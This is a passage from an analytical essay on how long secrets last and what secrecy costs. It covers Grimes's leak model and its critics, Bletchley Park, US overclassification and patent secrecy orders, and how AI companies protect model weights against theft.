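The hard part is finding *p*, which Grimes estimated from three scandals that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet communications. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis so they could observe the disease. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about unsound forensic tests before the scandal became public. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, then calculated the smallest *p* that fit this assumption.

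| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

These calculations use the lowest estimate of the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, about four in a million, because it is the most favourable to people trying to keep a secret. A secret held by 1,000 people then has about a 4 percent chance of coming out within ten years. If 100,000 people hold it, the chance reaches about 63 percent within three years. To keep the risk below 5 percent, a group can have up to 2,531 members if the secret must last five years, but no more than 125 if it must last a century.

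These results depend heavily on the headcounts, which Grimes admits are rough. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the whole staff of the NSA, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the estimate of *p* would be 30 times higher. The choice of scandal matters even more. With the FBI figure, the chance that 1,000 people expose a secret within ten years is about 89 percent instead of 4 percent.

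### What the critics found

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that Grimes's curves for groups that shrink as their members die showed the probability of exposure rising and later falling. That is impossible, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again.

Grimes had put a changing rate into an equation that works only for a constant rate. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the two worked examples above, did not change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected equation with essentially the same *p*.

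The constant-size formula gives an odd result for very large groups. Its yearly rate can never exceed one, so even a secret held by a billion people would have only a 63 percent chance of coming out in its first year. Compounding each person's yearly risk directly avoids this. It gives about a 71 percent chance of a leak for 100,000 people over three years, and almost exactly Grimes's answer for 1,000 people over ten.

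Other critics thought three cases were far too few. Martin Robbins wrote in the same discussion that nobody could derive a general value of *p* from three figures when one was more than 50 times the others. The economist Richard Tol agreed that so few observations could not support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the journal editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously chosen the lowest.

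The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the secrets that haven't. Suppose 100 agencies, each with 30,000 people, hold one secret apiece, and three of those secrets come out after six years. A researcher who knew only about those three would get Grimes's estimate of *p*, while one who could count all 100 would get an estimate about 24 times lower.

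Grimes accepts that this might make his figure too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than compensate. They may for PRISM, but nobody can know how many successful secrets are missing. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Hagen examined several sources cited for the claim that conspiracies usually fail. He judged Grimes's paper perhaps the best of them, but concluded that the claim is poorly supported and that at least some types of conspiracy probably don't tend to fail.

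There are further reasons to doubt the number for technical secrets. Each of Grimes's cases involved conduct that an insider thought wrong, whereas few engineers feel a moral duty to publish a submarine's noise level. This could make *p* lower for ordinary weapons research. But Grimes counts only public exposure by insiders. He leaves out discovery by outsiders, and his data might never include a spy who secretly supplies one foreign government. The formula is most useful for comparing arrangements. While the risk is small, halving the number of people who know a secret roughly halves the chance that one of them exposes it, whatever *p* is.

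### How soon companies learn each other's secrets

In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly their technical secrets reached rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year.

The task force's more pessimistic guess was also one year, although the two figures measure different things. A competitor can buy a new product and take it apart, which a foreign government usually can't do with a missile. Companies also can't threaten employees with decades in prison for leaking. But the survey raises a doubt about the task force's advice to concentrate protection on drawings and production techniques, which its members compared to the information that companies keep from competitors. According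 to Mansfield, much of that company information leaks fast.

A firm that learns how a rival's product works still needs time and money to bring a copy to market. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports an earlier study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators took about 70 percent as long as the original developer and spent about 65 percent as much. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent of the original time or longer than the original. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the first firm had experience that its rivals lacked and that no patent described.

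The two studies together suggest how much of a company's lead comes from secrecy. Suppose a firm spends five years developing a machine, and a rival learns the details a year after the launch, then needs 70 percent of the original time to copy it. The rival's version appears four and a half years after the first. Secrecy accounts for one year of that lead, and the work of copying accounts for the other three and a half. This is only an illustration, but it roughly agrees with another of Mansfield's findings, that competitors imitated 60 percent of successful patented products within four years.

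*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations by American firms, found that the typical lag before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's one year but compatible with it, because a citation shows that a firm has used an idea, which usually happens well after the firm first hears of it.

### Thirty years of silence about Bletchley Park

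The wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park is the best-known case of a large group keeping a secret. Its staff read messages that the German armed forces enciphered on Enigma and other machines, and the Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. The staff grew from about 150 in 1939 to nearly 10,000 by 1945. The historian Chris Smith told Anglotopia (2026) that Bletchley kept its work secret "with great difficulty".

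Compartmentalization helped keep the work at Bletchley secret. According to The Register (2015), most people there did not know what their colleagues in other huts were doing. Even couples who had met there could not legally discuss their work with each other. A typist who had seen one kind of message could have revealed that something secret went on at Bletchley, but not how much of the German traffic Britain was reading.

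In July 1945 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee told the military chiefs that the existence of this intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed". According to *Policing the Past* (2004), GCHQ wanted to use the same methods against future enemies. It also feared that Germans would claim they had not been fairly beaten, as many had after 1918. But the committee doubted the secret would last even a few years, because historians would soon be able to compare German and British records and might notice how quickly Allied commanders had reacted to German plans.

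The government therefore gave the public a different account. It told official historians the secret, made them promise in writing to keep it, and had their drafts checked. Officials removed references to Ultra from the memoirs of generals and ministers, and persuaded the Americans and the Commonwealth to cooperate. Winston Churchill willingly left Ultra out of his own history of the war. As late as 1968, a book on British naval intelligence was published with asterisks in place of passages the author had to delete.

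Parts of the story came out anyway, but few people noticed. Polish codebreakers had first broken Enigma before the war and shared their work with France and Britain, so some people who knew were beyond the reach of British law. A Polish book described the break in 1967, and Gustave Bertrand, a former French intelligence officer, told much of the story in a French book in 1973. Deutsch recalls in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* that Bertrand's book attracted little attention in Britain or America because few people there read foreign works. Earlier claims had often appeared beside doubtful stories, and readers had dismissed both.

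The silence ended in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a retired Royal Air Force officer, published *The Ultra Secret* in English. Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Winterbotham was breaking an oath of lifelong secrecy that he had himself administered to recruits. But he may not have been entirely defying the government, since officials had somewhat relaxed the ban on mentioning Ultra that spring, according to *Ultra revelations*.

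Bletchley is a useful check on Grimes's numbers. With his lowest value of *p*, 10,000 people would have about a 69 percent chance of exposing a secret in the 29 years from 1945 to 1974. If only 1,000 of them understood enough to give it away, the chance falls to about 11 percent. The long silence is unsurprising on his lowest estimate, but would have been almost impossible on the FBI estimate. Bletchley's staff were proud of what they had done and had no wrongdoing to report. The case also contradicts the model's assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Bertrand's leak was nearly complete, but it made little difference to what the British public believed.

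The Soviet Union had found out much sooner. John Cairncross, a British civil servant who worked at Bletchley during the war, was a Soviet agent. According to the publisher's summary of Smith's biography of him, *The Last Cambridge Spy*, he passed on raw decrypts that influenced the outcome of the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. Soviet intelligence therefore knew that Britain was reading German ciphers within about four years of the start of the war, while the British public learned of it after about 35.

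This weakens one of GCHQ's reasons for secrecy, because the most likely future enemy in 1945, the Soviet Union, already had intelligence produced at Bletchley. British officials may not have known that. Cairncross confessed to MI5 in 1964, and according to the Society of Antiquaries of Scotland, the British state covered up the confession. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB defector, publicly accused him only in 1990. Secrecy about Bletchley may still have been useful against other governments, which could have kept trusting cipher machines that Britain knew how to attack.

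### Adding the routes together

A rival can learn a secret through public disclosure, through a spy or by discovering it independently. The secret lasts against that rival until the first of these happens. Nobody has measured the rates of all three routes for any real secret, so the numbers that follow are invented to show how the routes combine.

Suppose disclosure happens at a rate of 0.05 a year, successful spying at 0.10 and independent discovery at 0.20. If the three routes are independent and their rates stay constant, the rates add up to 0.35 a year, and a secret lasts an average of 1/0.35, or about 2.9 years.

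Perfect security would eliminate disclosure and spying, but independent discovery would continue at a rate of 0.20 a year, so the average life would rise only to 1/0.20, or five years. No amount of government spending on guards, vetting and monitoring could extend it further. If outsiders were much less likely to make the discovery, say at a rate of 0.02 a year, the same security would raise the average life to 50 years.

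| Security | Average life if independent discovery runs at 0.20 a year | Average life if it runs at 0.02 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure at 0.05 and spying at 0.10 | 2.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Both of those rates halved | 3.6 years | 10.5 years |
| No disclosure or spying | 5 years | 50 years |

A government deciding where to spend its security budget should therefore ask how soon outsiders could discover each secret themselves. A general scientific result that several countries are pursuing belongs in the middle column. A list of agents' names would have a rate of independent discovery close to zero, because research could not reproduce it.

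Secrets also vary widely around the average. With a total rate of 0.35, half of all such secrets are out within two years, but about 17 percent last longer than five years and 3 percent longer than ten. Two people looking at the same set of secrets could therefore disagree, one siding with Bush because he remembers the long-lived ones and the other with Seitz's task force because he remembers the early losses.

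Real rates are unlikely to stay constant. Quist quotes a British view that the need for secrecy fades with events whose timing usually can't be predicted. A weapon's first deployment is one such event, and a new scientific instrument can suddenly let many people make a discovery. Suppose no outsider has the instrument needed to make the discovery for the first four years, and outsiders then make it independently at a rate of 0.20 a year. The secret then lasts about 4.6 years on average with the original rates of disclosure and spying, and nine years with perfect security. Good security helps most in the early period, when rivals have no other way to get the information.

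The routes also affect one another. A larger project has more people who might talk to reporters or spy for a foreign government, so disclosure and spying tend to rise together. A partial leak can speed up independent discovery because researchers learn which approach works, as might have happened if GCHQ had revealed in 1973 that public-key cryptography was possible. Spying can also slow a rival's own research if its managers wait for more stolen information instead of paying for experiments. Catching the spy may then push the rival to resume its own research, so the government gains less time than the sum of the rates would suggest.

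## What secrecy costs the institutions that use it

Better security makes some secrets last longer, but it costs a government money and makes its work slower and less informed. Some of that money goes to guarding information that was marked secret even though its release would do no real harm. Official reviewers have complained about this practice, called overclassification, since at least Charles Coolidge's committee in 1956.

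### Why officials mark too much

When an official stamps a harmless document Secret, the government spends money for years on safes, vetting readers and later reviews, and the official bears none of the expense. But if she leaves a document unmarked and it helps an adversary, she may lose her job. Obama's executive order allows agencies to punish improper classification as well as improper disclosure, but a needless marking rarely causes damage that anyone can trace to the person who made it.

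Suppose guarding a document costs $1,000 over its lifetime, and there is a one in 500 chance that releasing it would do $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $200, so the government would do better to leave it unmarked. But the official who decides will mark it, because marking it costs her nothing and leaving it unmarked carries a small risk to her career.

In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported on how this worked in practice. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* calls the study only the second analysis of government secrecy that Congress had authorized by statute. According to the commission's chapter *Rethinking Classification*, about 94 percent of classification decisions were derivative, and an estimated three million government and industry employees could make them. Most had little or no formal training. Many did not have to put their names on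 their decisions, and few were evaluated on how well they classified.

Much of the classification was habit. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it was under cover. The memo would have been unclassified without the name. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word. When the commission's staff asked why certain slides were secret, one answer was, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Some officials admitted to classifying information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise.

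Derivative classifiers now have to identify themselves, but they still have an incentive to mark too much. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recalled being told as a contractor: "when in doubt, mark it as CUI." CUI, or controlled unclassified information, is sensitive material below the level of Confidential. According to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, the Pentagon asked Congress in June 2026 for power to withhold some of this material from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Marking too cautiously would then do more harm to the public, while the official responsible would face no greater consequences.

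### How much is secret, and what it costs

Nobody knows how much information the American government classifies. The Information Security Oversight Office's *1997 Annual Report* counted 158,788 original decisions and about 6.4 million derivative ones in fiscal 1997. The last count, for fiscal 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The office then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

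The nearly eightfold rise in derivative decisions probably exaggerates the growth in secrets. A decision can cover one page or several hundred, and agencies estimated their totals from samples. Email also creates many decisions that add no new secrets. In fiscal 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office visited an agency that had reported hundreds of classified documents and found that most were email replies or forwarded copies.

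Presidents have tried to reduce classification by letting fewer people make original classification decisions. Almost 60,000 officials had that authority in the early 1970s, fewer than 5,400 in 1995, and 1,661 in fiscal 2024. Some of those who still have it do not need it. Four such officials at one agency had not made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years. These cuts could do little to reduce the number of derivative decisions, since a single entry in a classification guide can lead to thousands of them.

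The most recent usable figure for the total cost is also from fiscal 2017. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018) put it at more than $18.39 billion a year. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that contractors spent another $1.5 billion and that the government's own spending had almost doubled since 2009. Later figures are too erratic to add up. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had counted it differently.

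Estimates of how much of this secrecy is unnecessary differ even more. By the time of the Moynihan Commission, the oversight office had said for over a decade that between 1 and 10 percent of classified documents did not need to be secret. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought only 10 percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets". If costs were proportional to the number of secrets, unnecessary ones would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.8 billion in 2017 on the office's estimate, and about $16.6 billion on McDaniel's. Eliminating them would save less than that, because an agency that halves its secret files still needs guards and a secure network.

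Classified information reaches fewer of the people who could use it, which probably hurts institutions more than the money they spend on secrecy. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel at which board members and the oversight office's director discussed how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence. The board, an official advisory body, is still trying to get the government to release a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks of September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks had wanted the summary made public.

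### Does overclassification cause leaks?

Critics often add that too much secrecy weakens the protection of real secrets. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". The Moynihan Commission agreed, and thought that officials had lost trust in the system and that loyal officials now leaked almost routinely to win policy disputes.

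The best-known leakers, such as Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, don't seem to have leaked because they had seen too many pointless markings. Officials who leak to win an argument would still have that motive if the government classified less. Contempt for the markings may matter more in smaller lapses, such as talking too freely to a reporter or taking notes home. These lapses seldom reach a court, so the public record isn't enough to rule this out.

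Trends over time don't settle the question either. Derivative decisions multiplied between 1997 and 2017, but nobody has a matching count of leaks, and the rise in prosecutions partly reflects better computer records. Leaks may also cause overclassification, because an agency that has just lost a secret has good reason to mark more of its files. A fair test would compare similar offices that mark heavily with ones that mark sparingly, and count how often each loses information that both groups would consider secret. The commission seems to have relied mainly on what officials told it.

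Overclassification could also cause leaks in a simpler way, by giving too many people access. When routine information is secret, more people need clearances to do routine work, and some of them can then reach important secrets. Chelsea Manning could search diplomatic cables from all over the world. Such wide access raises the risk of a leak even if people respect classification markings as much as before. This explanation would not apply where an agency strictly enforces need-to-know. The claim that overclassification causes leaks is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and excessive access is a better explanation than lost respect for the markings.

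### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government can also impose secrecy on people who have never worked for it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies and must issue a secrecy order if one of them asks for it. While the order lasts, the inventor may not reveal the invention or apply for a patent abroad without permission, and the office will not grant an American patent. The NSA used the act against cryptographers in the 1970s.

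The fullest official review is the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). To have a patent secrecy order issued, an agency head needed only to believe that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and neither the patent office nor any higher authority reviewed that opinion. In practice, agency heads had delegated the decision to subordinates. No court had ever examined whether a particular order was justified.

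The committee used ship paint to show how much the standard could vary. During the Second World War the Navy developed a paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, up from about six months before. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand a rival a barrel of the paint and defy him to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application would give "the complete story" and so deserved a secrecy order. The Navy later developed a coating that could keep hulls free of barnacles for up to five years, but it patented that one openly and licensed it to 24 users.

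Secrecy can also create costs in unexpected places. In 1963 Conductron, an Air Force supplier, received a secrecy order on magnetic tiles that absorbed radar. The tiles were classified because a laboratory could have analysed them, and by 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap. Destroying all the waste tiles, including those at other sites, would have cost about $650,000 and required a blast furnace. Molten residue would have stuck to the furnace walls, so the furnace would have become classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970. Conductron had told the Air Force that the material had commercial uses, but the secrecy order stayed in force until 1975.

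Inventors can claim compensation, but few have done so. Witnesses told the committee that inventors had made 29 claims since 1945, while the armed services had requested tens of thousands of secrecy orders. The Defense Department settled three claims before litigation and five during it, and denied ten. It argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

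The number of patent secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. Until 1979 most orders could continue without review, because President Truman's emergency proclamation of 1950 was still in effect. Agencies must now renew each order every year. Even so, about 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s, according to patent office totals that the Federation of American Scientists published.

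### What wartime secrecy orders did to invention

The economist Daniel Gross studied an earlier and larger use of this power in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could identify the secret inventions and examine what happened to them, to later inventions that built on them, and to the companies that made them.

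He found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view during the war. But companies that received many orders in one field later shifted their patenting towards other fields. The orders also made it harder to turn the inventions into products, and reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. These effects outlasted the orders, so some of the harm came in peacetime, when the secrecy no longer protected anything.

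The study is some of the best evidence that secrecy can work and that it slows the country that uses it, but the evidence for both claims has limits. Officials chose the most militarily important inventions for secrecy orders, and because demand for weapons collapsed after the war, those inventions might have developed differently even without the orders. Secrecy can also keep a technology from the public but fail to keep it from spies. Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a working proximity fuze, a device that explodes a shell near its target, while the technology was still secret.

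### Mistakes made in secret

Secrecy can also worsen a government's decisions, because fewer people can notice an error. Before the First World War the Royal Navy needed a machine to predict where a moving ship would be when a shell reached it. Arthur Pollen, a businessman, designed one, but the Admiralty chose a rival system developed by Frederic Dreyer, a naval officer. The historian Jon Sumida argued in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989) that Pollen's was better, especially when the firing ship was turning.

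The Admiralty had for years paid Pollen to keep his work secret, so few people outside a small circle knew enough about both systems to challenge the choice of Dreyer's over Pollen's. In 1925 a royal commission awarded Pollen £30,000 after finding that Dreyer's machine had used parts of his design. If the choice was a mistake, secrecy was only one possible cause, since cost and personal hostility also influenced the decision. The historian John Brooks later defended Dreyer's system as adequate for the way the navy expected to fight.

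The American case is clearer. After 1945, officials guarded the number of atomic bombs so closely that senior people who needed the figure did not have it. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a forum post that cites the historian David Rosenberg, claims that top decision makers outside the Atomic Energy Commission, including President Truman, did not know the size of the stockpile as it grew. This is too strong for Truman, because the commission briefed him in April 1947. But he learned at that briefing that the country had very few bombs, none of them assembled. The commissioners gave him the figures in person and left them out of their written report.

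The United States had a good reason to hide the size of its atomic stockpile from Moscow, since knowing how small it was might have made Stalin bolder. But with the production figures from Klaus Fuchs, Soviet analysts may have been able to estimate the stockpile better than some of the American officers who were planning to use it.

The forum post blames similar barriers for the excesses of American nuclear planning in the 1950s. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, did not share its intelligence with outside analysts, so when RAND analysts found problems with its strategy of attacking Soviet forces, the command could dismiss their criticism as uninformed. Rivalry between the services and vague instructions from the White House also encouraged the build-up. The post recommends dividing secrets by task instead of by agency, so that everyone planning the same operation can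 see the same facts.

### Fewer secrets, better protected

These costs do not justify abandoning secrecy. The Moynihan Commission wanted strict protection for the identities of sources who could be killed if exposed, for intelligence methods that an adversary could defeat, and for information that would help terrorists. It argued, much as the Defense Science Board had in 1970, that agencies could protect such secrets better if they had fewer secrets overall. The commission proposed a law, which Congress never passed, that would normally have limited secrecy to ten years and required officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything.

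The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, made a similar case in 2009 for "high walls around the most sensitive information". *Systematic Overclassification of Defense Information Poses Challenge for President Obama's Secrecy Review* (History News Network, 2009) reports that the Air Force had just refused to acknowledge that American forces went on higher alert during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The Air Force claimed that disclosure would seriously damage national security. But newspapers had reported the alert at the time and other agencies had since declassified documents about it, so reviewers spent their time guarding a fact that was already public.

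Secrets can also become more useful when fewer of them are tightly restricted. In the mid-1990s American intelligence moved about 95 percent of the satellite pictures in one restricted category down to the ordinary Secret level. Many more soldiers could then use them, because relatively few had clearances above Secret.

Deciding which secrets to give up is difficult because an official can't always predict which facts a rival could piece together, or which will matter in ten years. Caution therefore leads to some overclassification that no reform could remove. But officials would judge doubtful cases more carefully if needless secrecy had consequences for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a marking. It would also require each agency to spend an amount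 equal to 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification. At the 2017 level of spending, that would be about $1.8 billion a year across the government. In fiscal 2024, the government had the equivalent of only 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification.

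## How AI companies guard their models and research

AI companies also have to choose between protecting a lot of information loosely and protecting a little of it well. As private firms, they rely mostly on employment contracts, trade-secret law and their own computer security instead of classification and clearances. Some researchers and former officials think these protections are too weak, because foreign intelligence services now have good reason to steal from the companies.

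### What there is to steal

An AI company's most valuable files are its model weights. A thief who has them avoids the cost of training and can remove the company's safeguards. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, note that these files can take up terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could easily copy them.

The size of a model's files gives a company some protection if the company limits how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the company let only ten gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the same theft would take 200 days.

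Limits of this kind don't protect anything small. The code that trains and runs a model fits on a portable drive. A researcher can remember an algorithmic insight and explain it in a short conversation. Plans, such as what the company will train next or how many chips it has ordered, are just as easy to pass on.

| What a thief might take | Size | Who needs it for their work | What the thief still needs |
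|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Up to terabytes | A small group | Computing power |
| Code | Small enough for a portable drive | Many engineers | Computing power, data and people who understand the code |
| Algorithmic insights | Often a few sentences | Much of the research staff | A team that can test the idea and train a model with it |
| Plans | A document or a conversation | Managers and some staff | Little, but plans soon go out of date |

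Sella Nevo, who led RAND's research on protecting weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work at an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights. A company can therefore give fewer people access without dismissing anyone. If each person with access had a one in ten thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year, cutting the number of such people from 2,000 to 50 would lower the yearly risk of a theft from about 18 percent to about 0.5 percent.

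Restricting insights in the same way is harder, because researchers need each other's ideas. OpenAI has tried since the summer of 2024 with a policy staff call "tenting", according to Babel's *OpenAI посилює безпеку, щоб захиститися від шпигунства з боку Китаю*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. The company also moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. It tightened these measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

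### RAND's five security levels

The usual way to describe how well a company protects its weights comes from a report by Nevo and his colleagues at RAND (2024). They identified 38 ways of getting at the weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimated how likely five kinds of attacker would be to succeed with each. They gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, and the most capable states more than an 80 percent chance.

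The five security levels match the five kinds of attacker. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers who put in a modest effort. SL3 is meant to stop organized criminals and most insiders. SL4 is meant to stop routine operations by leading intelligence services, and SL5 is meant to stop the operations those services care about most.

In May 2024 the RAND researchers recommended that companies keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer people access to them, hire outsiders to test their defences and set up programmes to detect insider threats. They said that none of their priority measures was widely used, but that companies could adopt them all within a year.

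The 2024 levels were guidelines that a company could interpret generously. In August 2026 RAND published a much more detailed standard for SL3 in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company should be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

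The list is long because a thief needs only one way in. If each of the 31 attack vectors gave an attacker an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would succeed about 80 percent of the time. Cutting each chance to 1 percent would reduce the overall chance to about 27 percent. Real attack vectors are not independent, since one good control can block several of them, but a company that secures its network and neglects its suppliers can still be attacked through those suppliers.

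Reaching SL5 would take far more than adding security controls. Tschirhart and Stockton describe intelligence organizations with more than 1,000 people, who can recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and study a building's power use for clues about the model inside. Nevo thinks a company would need data centres like the sealed rooms where governments handle classified material, with their own servers and no outside connection. Some of the protections RAND recommends against the most capable states are not yet feasible.

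Weights are also harder to protect once customers can use the model. Nevo said there was no reliable way to stop people from extracting sensitive information, including the weights, from an AI system on the internet. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. By contrast, cryptographers know from decades of experience that someone can use a good key millions of times without revealing it.

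### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Newmoney's *Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic*, a Greek account of the article, stresses that the rating measures how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

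Neither company seems to have disputed the rating. According to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed that it needed to invest more and called protecting advanced models a matter of national security. OpenAI said that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, including its own AI.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as a 186-page document covering February to July. According to The Free Press Journal (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading AI developer had reached the required level. Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible because it was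 embarrassing, but its claim about competitors is more convenient for the company and harder for outsiders to check.

Companies have a partial excuse, because RAND's detailed standard was only about three months old in December. A company that began work when it came out would probably not have finished. But RAND had described the levels and the most urgent measures two and a half years earlier.

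A company also has to protect a model before the public knows about it. In the August report, Anthropic described a system, "Model 2", that it had no plan to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). A thief may want such a model more than one that anybody can pay to use.

### Thefts and accidents so far

The best-known leak of model weights began in February 2023, when Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan. The source was presumably someone with approved access, though nobody has publicly identified them. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on ordinary computers, and two US senators asked Meta to explain the leak. That July, Meta let anyone download the next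 version. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, which learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024. The company did not inform the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody has shown what the hacker did with the information. Such messages can contain a company's most sensitive insights and plans, and a limit on large file transfers would not have protected them.

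Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to the confidential material he took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's specialized AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and the network cards that connect them. They would have helped someone build a data centre for training large models, but they did not include any model weights.

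While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's badge several times to make it look as if Ding was in the office while he was in China. In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

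A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, and the judge thought it did not fully reflect how serious the thefts were. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500.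 Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The harm to Google is hard to judge. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could read the documents and that there was no evidence he had sold anything, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury was right that a document can still be a trade secret when many people inside the company can read it. But if so many people could open these documents, Google had made them easy to steal.

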